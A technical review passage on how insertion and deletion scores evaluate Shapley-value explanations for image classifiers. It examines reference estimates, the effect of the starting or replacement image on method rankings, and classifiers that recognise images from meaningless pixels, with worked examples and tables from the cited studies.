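For images, the best reference values come from work on vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a grid of patches. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) used FastSHAP's objective to train an explainer, ViT Shapley, that estimates values for 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 subsets to converge for such a network, and ViT Shapley was about as accurate as KernelSHAP was after 120,000 runs of the classifier.

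ViT Shapley's training used far fewer subsets per image. Covert and colleagues drew 32 subsets for each training image in each of 100 passes through the data, or 3,200 per image. The explainer can be more accurate than one would expect from 3,200 subsets because it learns from many similar images.

Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined this effect directly on Imagenette in *Stochastic Amortization*. Their reference values came from KernelSHAP with one million subsets per image, while the usual software defaults to 2,440 subsets for 196 features. If random error shrinks with the square root of the number of subsets, the reference values have about a twentieth of the error of a default run, so they are accurate enough to compare ordinary estimates.

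They then trained a network to predict rough KernelSHAP estimates, the noisiest of which used only 512 subsets per image. The network's predictions were much closer to the reference values than the training estimates were. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets, about ten times as many as the training estimates used.

This works because random errors cancel out over many training images. If $\tilde\phi$ is a noisy estimate that is correct on average, and $\hat\phi$ is the network's prediction, then

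$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\tilde\phi\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2+\text{noise},$$

where the noise term does not depend on the network. Minimising the error against noisy estimates therefore also minimises the error against the true values $\phi$. Systematic errors do not cancel, and training on a biased estimator called SGD-Shapley gave poor results.

On datasets of 250 to 10,000 images, the trained network had a lower error than separate KernelSHAP runs with the same computing budget. Covert and colleagues also compared it with FastSHAP's training method. The two were about equally accurate, and both were significantly more accurate than estimating each image separately.

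These results are relevant to the 2021 anomaly, in which the noisy KernelSHAP-S maps had the highest Inclusion AUC. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP-S with the software's default settings, so they probably used about 2,440 subsets per image, whereas a vision transformer needs more than 100,000. If the later findings also hold for their ResNet-50 classifier, FastSHAP's maps were more accurate than the KernelSHAP-S maps, despite having a lower Inclusion AUC.

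This is probably the best evidence from photographs that a higher Inclusion AUC can accompany less accurate Shapley values. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody measured the errors of the 2021 maps and the 2021 explainer was a different network from the later ones.

### Insertion scores for an accurate estimator

Covert and colleagues also tested ViT Shapley with insertion and deletion, using the probability of the true class. The test covered photographs from Imagenette, X-rays of bones and joints from the MURA dataset, and photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs (Pets). The table shows some of the methods they compared:

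| Method | Insertion, Imagenette | Deletion, Imagenette | Insertion, MURA | Deletion, MURA | Insertion, Pets | Deletion, Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.945 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.946 | 0.505 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 | 0.936 | 0.653 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.837 | 0.717 |
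| Random ranking | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.845 |

This comparison leaves out KernelSHAP, the reference used to measure ViT Shapley's accuracy. It can therefore test only a weaker prediction, that an accurate Shapley estimate should beat methods that don't aim to estimate Shapley values. On insertion, ViT Shapley beats those methods for Imagenette and MURA, but it ties with RISE on Pets.

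The test also favoured ViT Shapley somewhat, because its values and the curves used the same removal rule, in which the classifier ignores hidden patches. RISE and leave-one-out made their maps by setting hidden patches to zero, and Hama and colleagues had found that such a mismatch with the curves can greatly reduce a method's score.

The random ranking had an insertion score of 0.951 on Imagenette. Since the maximum is 1, any other ranking could improve on it by less than 0.05. When a classifier can recognise the object from a few random patches, insertion scores barely distinguish good rankings from random ones, and a Shapley estimate could contain large errors without scoring much lower. Deletion scores on the same images ranged from 0.691 to 0.951.

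Insertion separates the methods better for classes other than the true one. Averaged over the other nine Imagenette classes, ViT Shapley scored 0.093, RISE 0.023 and the random ranking 0.005. The classifier seldom gives these classes any probability, so a map scores well only if it ranks the few patches that support them near the top.

More recent work has added new estimators but no reference values. In *SALVAGE*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer to fit the classifier's probabilities on masked images and compared it with other methods by the difference between the insertion and deletion scores. On Imagenette, Salvage scored 51.3 percentage points, ViT Shapley 40.3 and RISE 22.9. Most of the advantage came from deletion, since the three methods had similar insertion scores.

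Salvage does not necessarily give more accurate Shapley values. It converts the sum of the patch values into a probability, and it uses its current importance estimates to choose many of its training masks. The proof behind FastSHAP's objective, which ViT Shapley uses, does not cover these changes, so they may improve the ranking while moving the values further from the Shapley values.

To test more than the ranking, Naouar and colleagues added versions of both scores that select patches at random, with probabilities based on their importance. They averaged these scores over 128 masks for each number of patches. The scores depend on the relative sizes of the importance values, but they do not measure distance from the Shapley values.

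### Networks with relevant pixels known by design

Another way to obtain a known answer is to build the classifier by hand. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued that designing the images is not enough, because a trained network may ignore some of the features its designers consider relevant. They trained a network on two pictures, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge. It classified both correctly, but further tests showed it used only the small shapes. They therefore set the weights of their test networks themselves.

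One of these networks counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and returns the remainder after division by 30. Another counts the pixels of each of four colours and predicts the most common colour. For that network, pixels of the predicted colour are positive evidence, pixels of the other three colours are negative evidence, and background pixels are irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues ranked explanation methods by how well their maps matched the relevant pixels, then compared this ranking with the ones from insertion and deletion. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They also published the rankings themselves, and recomputing the correlations from these gives different figures for the colour network:

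| Setting | Insertion, as reported | Insertion, recomputed | Deletion, as reported | Deletion, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pixels | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Four colours, with erratic responses | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.47 | −0.19 |
| Four colours, without erratic responses | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The close agreement for white pixels is unimpressive because the way it was scored almost guaranteed it. The remainder drops to zero at every thirtieth white pixel, so an ordinary insertion curve would make no sense. The researchers instead counted a step as correct whenever the restored pixel changed the output, which happens exactly when the pixel is white, so the adapted score counts relevant pixels directly.

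The experiment on the colour network used the ordinary scores, with hidden pixels filled in black. The images have a dark grey background, and the network was built to respond erratically to any unfamiliar colour, including black. This imitates how a trained network can behave on out-of-distribution images. Of the eight methods, Integrated Gradients ranked first on insertion but seventh when its explanations were compared with the relevant pixels.

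Agreement was better without the erratic responses in both sets of figures. The cause is less certain than it looks from the table, because the two colour rows also use different definitions of the truth. The row with erratic responses counts only pixels of the winning colour, while the other counts all coloured pixels. According to the paper's appendix, the network in the last row was still susceptible to unfamiliar colours. With only eight methods, a correlation below about 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

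Even perfect agreement would not validate the score for Shapley values, because a pixel can be relevant by design and still have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose the starting image is black and an image for the counting network has 100 white pixels. The remainder is 10, and all white pixels play the same part, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1. With 120 white pixels, the remainder is 0, the same as for the black image, so each white pixel has a Shapley value of 0, even though adding any one of them always changes the output.

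### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published the direct test for photographs, which would measure both Inclusion AUC and distance from reference Shapley values for the same estimators on the same images. Covert and colleagues had most of what this test requires: reference values from a million subsets, KernelSHAP estimates from smaller numbers of subsets, and trained explainers. Scoring each map would have taken only 197 more runs of the classifier. For simpler pictures, the exact values that Boetius and colleagues computed for an MNIST digit could serve as the reference.

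Computing the reference values takes the most time. KernelSHAP-S took about 35 seconds per Imagenette image in 2021. If that was for 2,440 subsets, a million subsets would take about four hours per image on the same hardware, and 100 images would take about 17 days, which is long but feasible.

There is also a way to compare the accuracy of two estimators without any reference values. Covert and colleagues proved that the training loss limits an explainer's error. Let $L$ be the average squared difference between $v(S)$ and the prediction from the estimated values, with subsets drawn using KernelSHAP's weights, and let $L^*$ be the same average for the exact Shapley values. They state the result as an upper limit, but for a single picture it is an equality as long as the estimates add up to the right total:

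$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2=2H_{d-1}\,(L-L^*),\qquad H_{d-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{d-1}.$$

This holds for the three-region picture. Over six equally weighted subsets, the squared errors sum to 0.04 for the exact values 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and to 0.08 for the alternative values 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The averages differ by 0.04/6, and multiplying by $2H_2 = 3$ gives 0.02, which should be the squared distance between the two sets of values. It matches the direct calculation, since two of the values are off by 0.1 each.

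$L^*$ is unknown for a photograph, but it is the same for every estimator, so it cancels out of the difference between two estimators' losses. Apart from sampling error, the estimator with the lower loss on new random subsets is closer to the exact Shapley values. Covert and colleagues recommend the loss for choosing between explainers, but not for measuring absolute accuracy. The explainer designs they tried had losses between 4.318 and 4.351 on test images. When differences are this small, a reliable comparison may need many subsets.

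## How the starting image changes the score

What fills the hidden regions of an image affects a standard classifier's Shapley values, estimates of those values, and the loss that compares two estimates. An inclusion curve starts from an image made entirely of this filling, so the choice of starting image affects most of the curve. Some choices raise or lower every method's score by a similar amount, which does little harm, but others change which method ranks first.

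### Plain colours, blur and noise

A plain grey image contains no information about the picture, but any patch restored on top of it has a sharp edge. Petsiuk and colleagues feared that the model could mistake an oval patch for a balloon because of this edge. An edge can also favour the correct class. If a map restores a patch in the shape of a bird, the model may predict "bird" from the outline, even if the pixels inside it add little.

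A plain colour also hides objects of that colour. Hama and colleagues cite an earlier observation that a method with a solid-colour reference cannot give any importance to pixels of the same colour. Consider a black cat on a white sofa, in a picture with four cat regions and six sofa regions. On a black starting image, restoring the cat changes nothing, and the cat's outline appears only as the sofa returns. Suppose the classifier recognises it once three sofa regions are back. On a white starting image, restoring the sofa changes nothing, and suppose two cat regions are enough. If the class score jumps from 0 to 1 at step $k$ of 10, the area is $(10.5-k)/10$:

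| Ranking | Black starting image | White starting image |
|---|---|---|
| Cat first, then sofa | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Sofa first, then cat | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The two columns use the same picture, classifier and rankings, but a different ranking scores higher in each. The exact Shapley values also change. With a black starting image, each sofa region has a value of 1/6 and each cat region has 0. With a white one, each cat region has 1/4 and each sofa region has 0.

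A blurred starting image has no hard edges and hides no particular colour, but it already contains some of the evidence. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) measured how much, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and VMamba, a classifier that processes a picture as several sequences of patches. They compared the predicted class's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, for each photograph and for a starting image. The average gap was 8.94 for a mean-colour image, 8.93 for black and 8.95 for noise. For blurs with a standard deviation of 20, 10 and 5 pixels, it was 8.53, 7.76 and 5.28. The gap was therefore about 41% smaller with the lightest blur than with the mean colour, and about 5% smaller with the heaviest.

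"Blur" can therefore mean many different starting images, and a light blur raises the score of every ranking. This probably helps explain why, in the test described earlier, a random mask on ResNet-18 scored 0.31 from a blurred image and 0.13 from grey.

Black and the mean colour left almost the same gap, so the total to be shared among the pixels was nearly identical. But when Kakati and Puhan used each in turn as the reference for their own explanation method, that total went to different pixels, and the two resulting maps had a rank correlation of only 0.11.

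A starting image of random noise hides the picture without favouring a colour, but it adds a fine texture that photographs rarely have. Every draw of noise is different, so a careful evaluator averages the score over several. According to Hama and colleagues, Samek and colleagues chose noise partly because it produces images unlike natural ones.

Two papers that both fill hidden pixels with zeros may be using different starting images. Zero is black if the evaluator applies it to the original pixel values. But most classifiers first subtract the average colour of their training images, and zero after that step is the average colour, which is how Kakati and Puhan use it.

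### The same maps with a different replacement

To isolate the effect of the replacement, an experiment has to keep the maps fixed. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this for three methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier. One of the three was their own Ra-NEM, a network trained to produce rankings that do well on insertion and deletion curves. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better:

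| Method | Blur | Zero | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.261 | 0.466 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.198 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.191 | 0.138 |

The scores change a good deal with the starting image. Ra-NEM's score is over 40% lower with blur than with zero. The methods rank in the same order in all three columns, although RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Møller and colleagues conclude that the scores are sensitive to the replacement but that the ranking of methods appears stable.

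For their main results on the same classifier, they followed the 2018 convention: they inserted pixels into a blurred image and deleted pixels by setting them to zero. Ra-NEM still came first with 0.468, but Integrated Gradients scored 0.332, ahead of RISE at 0.253. The order of those two methods therefore depends on whether both curves use the same replacement.

Deletion ends in zeros in both the "zero" column and the main results, so if both sets of results come from the same maps and images, subtracting one from the other cancels the deletion curve and leaves only the change in insertion. Inserting into a blur instead of zeros raised the area for Integrated Gradients by 0.141, left Ra-NEM's almost unchanged (up 0.002) and lowered RISE's by 0.014. Integrated Gradients tends to pick scattered pixels, while RISE picks smooth patches. Scattered pixels look like speckle on a plain background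 but sharpen the existing scene in a blurred photograph, which may be why only Integrated Gradients gained so much.

The same subtraction for deletion shows that ending in a blur instead of zeros raised the deletion area by 0.055 for RISE, 0.172 for Integrated Gradients and 0.207 for Ra-NEM. A higher deletion area is worse, and an increase would be expected if a blurred photograph still contains evidence for the class. Ra-NEM had the best ranking, and its score rose the most because the blur preserved much of the evidence that its first deletions removed when pixels were set to zero.

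Kakati and Puhan also kept their maps fixed while changing the replacement. They compared MambaLIFT, their explanation method for VMamba, with an earlier one called MambaLRP on 1,000 photographs that they had not used for choosing settings. They removed pixels in steps of 10%, once with the least important first (an inclusion curve in reverse) and once with the most important first, and subtracted the second area from the first. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for MambaLIFT's lead, measured in logits, on a small and a larger version of the classifier:

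| Replacement | VMamba-T (small) | VMamba-B (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.223 to 0.347 | 0.032 to 0.158 |
| Blur (standard deviation 10 pixels) | 0.003 to 0.118 | −0.029 to 0.087 |

With the mean colour as the starting image, MambaLIFT was significantly better on both classifiers. With a blurred starting image, its lead was close to zero on the smaller classifier, and Kakati and Puhan describe the two methods as equivalent on the larger classifier. MambaLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients was far larger, between 0.95 and 1.70 across all the intervals, and held with both starting images.

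The combined score can also rank methods differently from inclusion alone. On the larger classifier with mean-colour replacement, MambaLRP had the larger inclusion area, 7.72 against 7.66 for MambaLIFT. MambaLIFT still had the better combined score because the classifier's score fell further when MambaLIFT's top pixels were removed first. These areas are not quite standard inclusion scores, because Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute value of their importance. Pixels that count strongly against the class therefore also return early.

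### Studies in which the order changed

Hama and colleagues provide a clear reversal on tabular data, in their experiment with particle collisions at CERN. For a table, the starting image becomes a starting point, meaning another set of values for the 16 features. They tried three kinds: a similar collision with a very different prediction, a collision chosen at random, and the average of all the data. The scores are areas above a straight line between the ends of the insertion curve:

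| Method | Similar collision | Random collision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 18.54 | 30.39 | 23.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.29 | 28.43 | 21.55 |
| LIME | 17.32 | 27.01 | 11.89 |
| Input×Gradient | 7.62 | 14.68 | 21.61 |
| Random order | −0.38 | 3.80 | 4.24 |

LIME scores far better than Input×Gradient with the first two starting points and far worse with the average. Input×Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's sensitivity to that feature and does not use the starting point. It therefore ranked the features of a given collision the same way in all three columns, so the differences in its score come only from the change in the test.

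Input×Gradient probably did well in the last column because it happened to use the same reference as the third test, the average. Hama and colleagues had rescaled every feature to have an average of zero, so multiplying by a feature's value amounted to multiplying by its distance from the average.

The starting image also affected how well insertion and deletion agreed. For the exact Shapley ranking, the correlation between the two scores across individual predictions was 0.82 with similar collisions, 0.59 with the average and −0.28 with random collisions. With random collisions, explanations that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other.

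For images, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues warned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) that rankings of explanation methods could be untrustworthy. Møller and colleagues cite their work for the point that such scores depend on what replaces the removed pixels, the number of steps, and whether removal starts with the most or the least important pixels.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, examined the problem with 40 ways of filling hidden regions, from a mean colour to content generated by a diffusion model. The rankings of the explanation methods changed with the filling, sometimes to the point of contradiction, and also with whether the most or least important features were removed first. The rankings became consistent when they combined both orders into one score, the area for removing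 the least important features first minus the area for removing the most important first.

This result fits the ConvNeXt scores well. The order of methods stays the same across the columns of the replacement table, each of which combines both directions with a single replacement, but it changes in the main results, which mix two replacements. The result also fits the theory, since Hama and colleagues' formula shows that the exact Shapley order maximises this difference when no more than two features interact at once. This does not make Inclusion AUC consistent when an evaluator reports it alone.

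Another approach is to design a better filling. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, argue that the shape of the hidden area can reveal the class even when its contents are gone, as when a grey hole in the shape of a bird still suggests a bird. Their method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the hole harder to detect by setting each hidden pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours and adding a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel each get a weight of 1/6, and the four at the corners each get 1/12. Many of the neighbours are hidden too, so ROAD solves for all the hidden pixels at once.

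With this filling, the method rankings from the two directions of removal agreed more closely. ROAD also took up to 99% less computing time than an older approach that retrains the classifier after each removal.

ROAD suits deletion better than inclusion. When most of the picture is visible, the pixels around a hole are a good guide to what should fill it. An inclusion curve starts with no visible pixels, and after the first few superpixels are added, ROAD spreads their colours smoothly across the rest of the picture. The filling also changes at every step, because restoring one region alters the hidden pixels around it. The curve therefore has no fixed starting image, and its value function differs from the one used to compute Shapley values with black or grey.

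### When the explanation and the test share a rule

Input×Gradient's success with the average is an example of a wider problem, which is that a method that removes features by the same rule as the test has an advantage over methods that use another rule or none. Hama and colleagues were not surprised that methods given the test's reference values scored higher, because those values define the score. In their other experiment, on house prices in Bangalore, the four methods that used the reference point had average insertion scores between 0.50 and 0.63, while Input×Gradient, which did not use it, scored 0.21.

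The same effect may be present in the 2021 FastSHAP experiment. On CIFAR-10, KernelSHAP-S scored 0.86 and KernelSHAP with zeros scored 0.78. The surrogate model used by KernelSHAP-S matched the evaluation model more closely, since both had been trained on masked images. This is weak evidence at most, because FastSHAP used the same surrogate and scored only 0.78.

Two Shapley methods from 2026 are designed to fill in hidden pixels the same way as their tests. *ShapBPT* divides a picture into nested regions that follow its colours and outlines, then computes Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but use only the combinations of regions that the nesting allows. Its main experiment, with 574 photographs and a ResNet50, made hidden pixels grey in both the explanation and the test.

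ShapBPT's closest competitor was a Shapley method with the same grey filling but rectangular regions, so neither had an advantage over the other in how well its filling matched the starting image. The rectangular version was slightly better on inclusion, and ShapBPT was better on exclusion. The comparison also included Grad-CAM, which hides nothing when it makes a map, so a lead over it is harder to interpret.

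*ShapBPT* also includes a test that needs no fill for hidden pixels. It replaces the classifier with a formula that returns the share of the object's pixels that are visible. ShapBPT beat the rectangular version at every computing budget in this test, so the choice of grey cannot explain that result.

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) goes further by using the same units, as well as the same filling, in the explanation and the test. It divides a picture into connected light and dark shapes, some nested inside others, and uses KernelSHAP to estimate a Shapley value for each. Both the explanation and the test hide a shape by turning it mid-grey. On ImageNet, averaged over three classifiers, MorphoSHAP had an insertion score of 0.876, compared with 0.847 for the rectangular Shapley method, 0.792 for ShapBPT and 0.685 for Grad-CAM.

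The test restores MorphoSHAP's picture one shape at a time, while other methods restore their own pixels or regions, so the scores are hard to compare. Suppose one of ten shapes covers 40% of the picture and is enough for the classifier. Restoring it first produces a jump at the first of ten steps and an area of 0.95. If the horizontal axis showed the share of pixels instead, the jump would come at 40% and the area would be about 0.6. The number of shapes also affects the score. When Prabhakaran and colleagues allowed more overlap between shapes, and so kept more of them, the insertion score rose from 0.854 to 0.902.

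They also tested MorphoSHAP with six replacements, on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and satellite images:

| Replacement | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour of the image | 0.882 | 0.252 |
| Mid-grey | 0.875 | 0.244 |
| Noise | 0.852 | 0.197 |
| White | 0.839 | 0.186 |
| Blur | 0.822 | 0.192 |
| Black | 0.786 | 0.337 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues call the method robust except for the drop with black, which they attribute mainly to unnatural-looking satellite images. But the insertion scores differ by up to 0.096, over three times MorphoSHAP's lead of 0.029 on ImageNet. The table includes no other methods, so it doesn't show whether MorphoSHAP would still lead with a different replacement. Blur also scored lower than grey on insertion, whereas it raised every method's score in the 2018 experiment, so even the direction of the effect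 depends on the method, the classifier and the pictures.

Matching a method's reference to the test's starting image does not always raise its score. Kakati and Puhan ran Integrated Gradients on VMamba-T with two kinds of reference and tested both with mean-colour replacement. Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 with a mean-colour reference and 2.54 with four noise references. Averaging over four references cannot fully explain the difference, because a single blurred reference scored 2.11 on a separate set of images. On those images, MambaLIFT also did better with noise references. Its best score was 4.10 with noise and 3.83 with the mean colour, which was just below MambaLRP's 3.85.

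These methods use the same reference as the test but run the classifier on different images. Integrated Gradients fades in all the pixels together from the reference, so it never runs the classifier on a picture with some pixels restored and others still hidden. KernelSHAP does run it on such pictures, so hiding pixels the same way the test does should help KernelSHAP more.

Ra-NEM does train on partly hidden pictures, but matching the replacement used in training to those used in the test made little difference either. Møller and colleagues trained versions of it with a single replacement each and tested them with blurred insertion and zero deletion. The version trained only on noise, which the test did not use, scored 0.465, compared with 0.464 for zeros, 0.450 for blur and 0.468 for all three together. These differences might be due to chance, since five identical training runs for another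 classifier varied by up to 0.021.

### Why Shapley estimates should be tested with their own rule

A Shapley estimator and the test can reasonably share a rule for filling hidden regions, because the rule is part of the definition of the values. An estimator that fills hidden regions with black estimates different numbers from one that fills them with white. In the picture of the cat, the exact Shapley values for a black starting image rank the sofa first. This ranking scores 0.75 in the black test and only 0.25 in the white one, even though the values contain no estimation error.

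The same thing happened with real data in Hama and colleagues' cohort Shapley experiment, where a fast approximation scored better on a mismatched test than the exact values it approximates.

Comparing estimators of the same Shapley values therefore requires using the same rule for hidden superpixels in every estimator, in any reference values, and in the curve. FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S could be compared this way, since both take their value function from a surrogate model. KernelSHAP with zeros estimates different Shapley values, and its score of 0.78 is weak evidence of how accurately it estimated them. A fair test of its accuracy would fill the hidden superpixels with zeros and run the original classifier.

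This argument does not extend to comparisons with other kinds of explanation. If a Shapley method beats Grad-CAM in a test that uses the Shapley method's own filling, part of the lead may come from using the same filling in both. Sharing a filling rule also doesn't show that the rule is sensible. An explanation that gives a black cat no importance can contain the exact Shapley values for its filling rule and still be useless to someone who wants to know why the classifier reported a cat. Repeating the test with another starting image can reveal this dependence on the filling, but a lower score would not show that the Shapley values were estimated badly.

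Averaging the value function over several starting images reduces the dependence on a single colour. Because Shapley values are additive, the new values are the averages of the old ones. The area under the curve for any fixed ranking averages in the same way. With black and white weighted equally, each cat region has a Shapley value of 1/8 and each sofa region 1/12, so the cat regions now rank first. This ranking scores 0.60, against 0.50 for the sofa-first ranking. Averaging gives a more sensible target, but it requires more classifier runs, and the exact Shapley ranking can still score lower than another ranking. Here, restoring two cat regions, then three sofa regions, then the rest would score 0.70.

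## Classifiers that recognise images from meaningless pixels

An inclusion curve rises early when the classifier recognises the picture from its first few regions. Those regions need not show anything recognisable to people, such as a dog's face, because image classifiers can be almost certain of a class when they see only scattered, meaningless pixels. A map that ranks such pixels first looks like noise but still gets a very high Inclusion AUC.

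### Near-certain predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied this behaviour in networks that were standard at the time, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They call it overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that are meaningless to people.

To find such pixels, they started with the full picture and masked one pixel at a time, replacing it with the average colour of the dataset. At each step they tried every remaining pixel and masked the one whose removal least reduced the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. Once the whole picture was masked, they restored the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reached a chosen threshold. This second stage is an insertion test that stops early.

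A CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels needs about 525,000 classifier runs, and an ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion. For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient of the classifier's confidence to choose which pixels to mask, 100 at a time. This shortcut can miss the smallest subsets, but the classifier still has to reach the threshold on every subset found.

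On CIFAR-10, three networks reached 99% confidence with an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or about 22 to 26 of the 1,024. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the pixels for 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the border of the photograph, away from the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the table and the rim of the plate, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

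In their other experiments, Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image and 10% in each ImageNet image. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly from these subsets, almost matching its 95.2% on full images. All three networks were slightly more confident on the subsets than on the full images. Four people shown 100 of the subsets classified 19.2% correctly on average, when guessing would get 10%. They got 40.0% right with 30% of the pixels visible and 68.2% with half.

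### Why these pixels earn a high score

The order in which the pixels were restored is a ranking, so it has an inclusion curve. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet18 reached a confidence of 0.99 after an average of 2.5% of the pixels had been restored. If the confidence then stays at that level, the area under the curve is at least 0.975 × 0.99, or 0.965. Most people would prefer a map that ranks the object's pixels first, but if the network responds only after 30% of the pixels have been restored, that map scores about 0.69.

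Superpixels make such patterns harder to find on photographs because each block shows a small piece of the scene. They help less on CIFAR-10. In the 2021 FastSHAP experiment, a superpixel covered only about five original pixels, so ten superpixels showed about as much of the image as one of the 5% subsets. This may help explain why the noisy KernelSHAP-S maps had a larger lead on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette, provided the patterns also worked on the separate evaluation model.

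Exact Shapley values would probably rank these pixels lower than the search did, because Shapley values average over all combinations of pixels, while the search needs only one combination that works. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, the networks did no better than guessing, so most small combinations contribute little. A map that ranks the pixels of a working combination first can therefore score higher than the exact Shapley ranking.

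### Faithful and plausible explanations

Nielsen and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, which people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, and faithful if the pixels it marks as important really are important to the model. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the rulers in its photographs, because dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a mole that already worries them. A faithful map for this classifier would highlight the ruler, even though a map that highlighted the mole would look more plausible.

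Inclusion AUC is meant to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues classify the 2018 insertion score as a faithfulness test because it checks whether restoring the features in an explanation reproduces the model's original response. The calculation does not depend on what a person would recognise.

Plausibility scores cannot replace a test of faithfulness. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, argue that a change in training can make a map overlap better with a tumour on a medical scan without making the classifier rely more on the tumour. Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that networks trained to withstand noise were not generally more explainable, although their maps looked more convincing.

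A noisy map with a high Inclusion AUC could therefore be faithful to a classifier that recognises images from pixels people find meaningless. Whether the map is faithful depends on why the classifier responds to those pixels.

### Real signal or accident of masking

The pixels may carry a real statistical signal. Sky and grass have typical colours, cameras and photographers produce consistent patterns, and a network can learn regularities that people never notice. In that case the score is correct, even though it looks wrong. Alternatively, the response may be an artefact of masking. A picture with 95% of its pixels missing is an out-of-distribution image, and the network's output for it may have little to do with how it recognises complete photographs.

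Carter and colleagues tested for a real signal by training new networks on the subsets alone. If the pixels carried no information about the class, these networks could not classify new images. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, with 5% of the pixels kept on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet:

| Training images | Test images | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Inception v3, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet |
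|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| Full | Selected pixels | 94.8 | 73.9 | 45.1 |
| Full | Random pixels | 10.1 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Selected pixels | Selected pixels | 95.0 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| Random pixels | Random pixels | 51.3 | 64.5 | 55.7 |

Networks trained on the selected pixels did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 as networks trained on full images. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels contain valid signals present in the datasets themselves.

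This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of pixels can also reveal the answer. For every test image, a network given the full image selected the pixels that best supported its own prediction. A new network could learn to use that selection as well as the pixels' colours. The accuracies suggest that this happened. ResNet20 normally classifies 92.5% of full CIFAR-10 images correctly, but it reached 94.9% when trained and tested on pixels selected by ResNet18, about the same as ResNet18's own accuracy. With pixels selected by the less accurate VGG16, ResNet18 dropped to 92.6%.

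Random pixels avoid this problem because their selection doesn't depend on the image's class. Networks trained on them still classified 51.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 64.5% of ImageNet images correctly, so a small share of the pixels does hold a good deal of real signal. That signal may be meaningful, since a tenth of a photograph's pixels, spread evenly, forms a rough copy of the whole scene.

The random pixels also provide direct evidence for the effect of masking. Inception v3 classified 0.75% of the images correctly when trained on full photographs and 64.5% when trained on random pixels. The images therefore contained enough information to classify many of them, but the network trained on photographs could not use it because it had not trained on images like these. As a result, an inclusion curve for a random ranking can stay low for a reason unrelated to which pixels matter.

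Retraining shows whether the pixels hold information, but not whether the original network used it. A better test is to give the same masked pictures to copies of that network trained from different random starting weights. Because the copies learn from the same data, most of them should share a response to a strong, common signal, but not a response that arose by chance in one network. Carter and colleagues tested other networks on the pixel subsets that one ResNet18 had classified with 94.8% accuracy. Another ResNet18 classified 25.8% of them correctly, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%.

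These figures are above the 10% expected from guessing, so part of the response is common to all the networks, but most of it is specific to one. Carter and colleagues suggest that the data contain many different valid patterns and that each network learns its own selection. That is possible, and if so, a pattern that other networks fail to recognise could still be valid. But we would also expect a network to classify its own subsets almost perfectly if the search had exploited that network's quirks. Training on partly masked images helps to separate these explanations, because the networks are then used to masking. When Carter and colleagues hid a fifth of the pixels at random during training and testing, the networks needed larger subsets to reach the same confidence.

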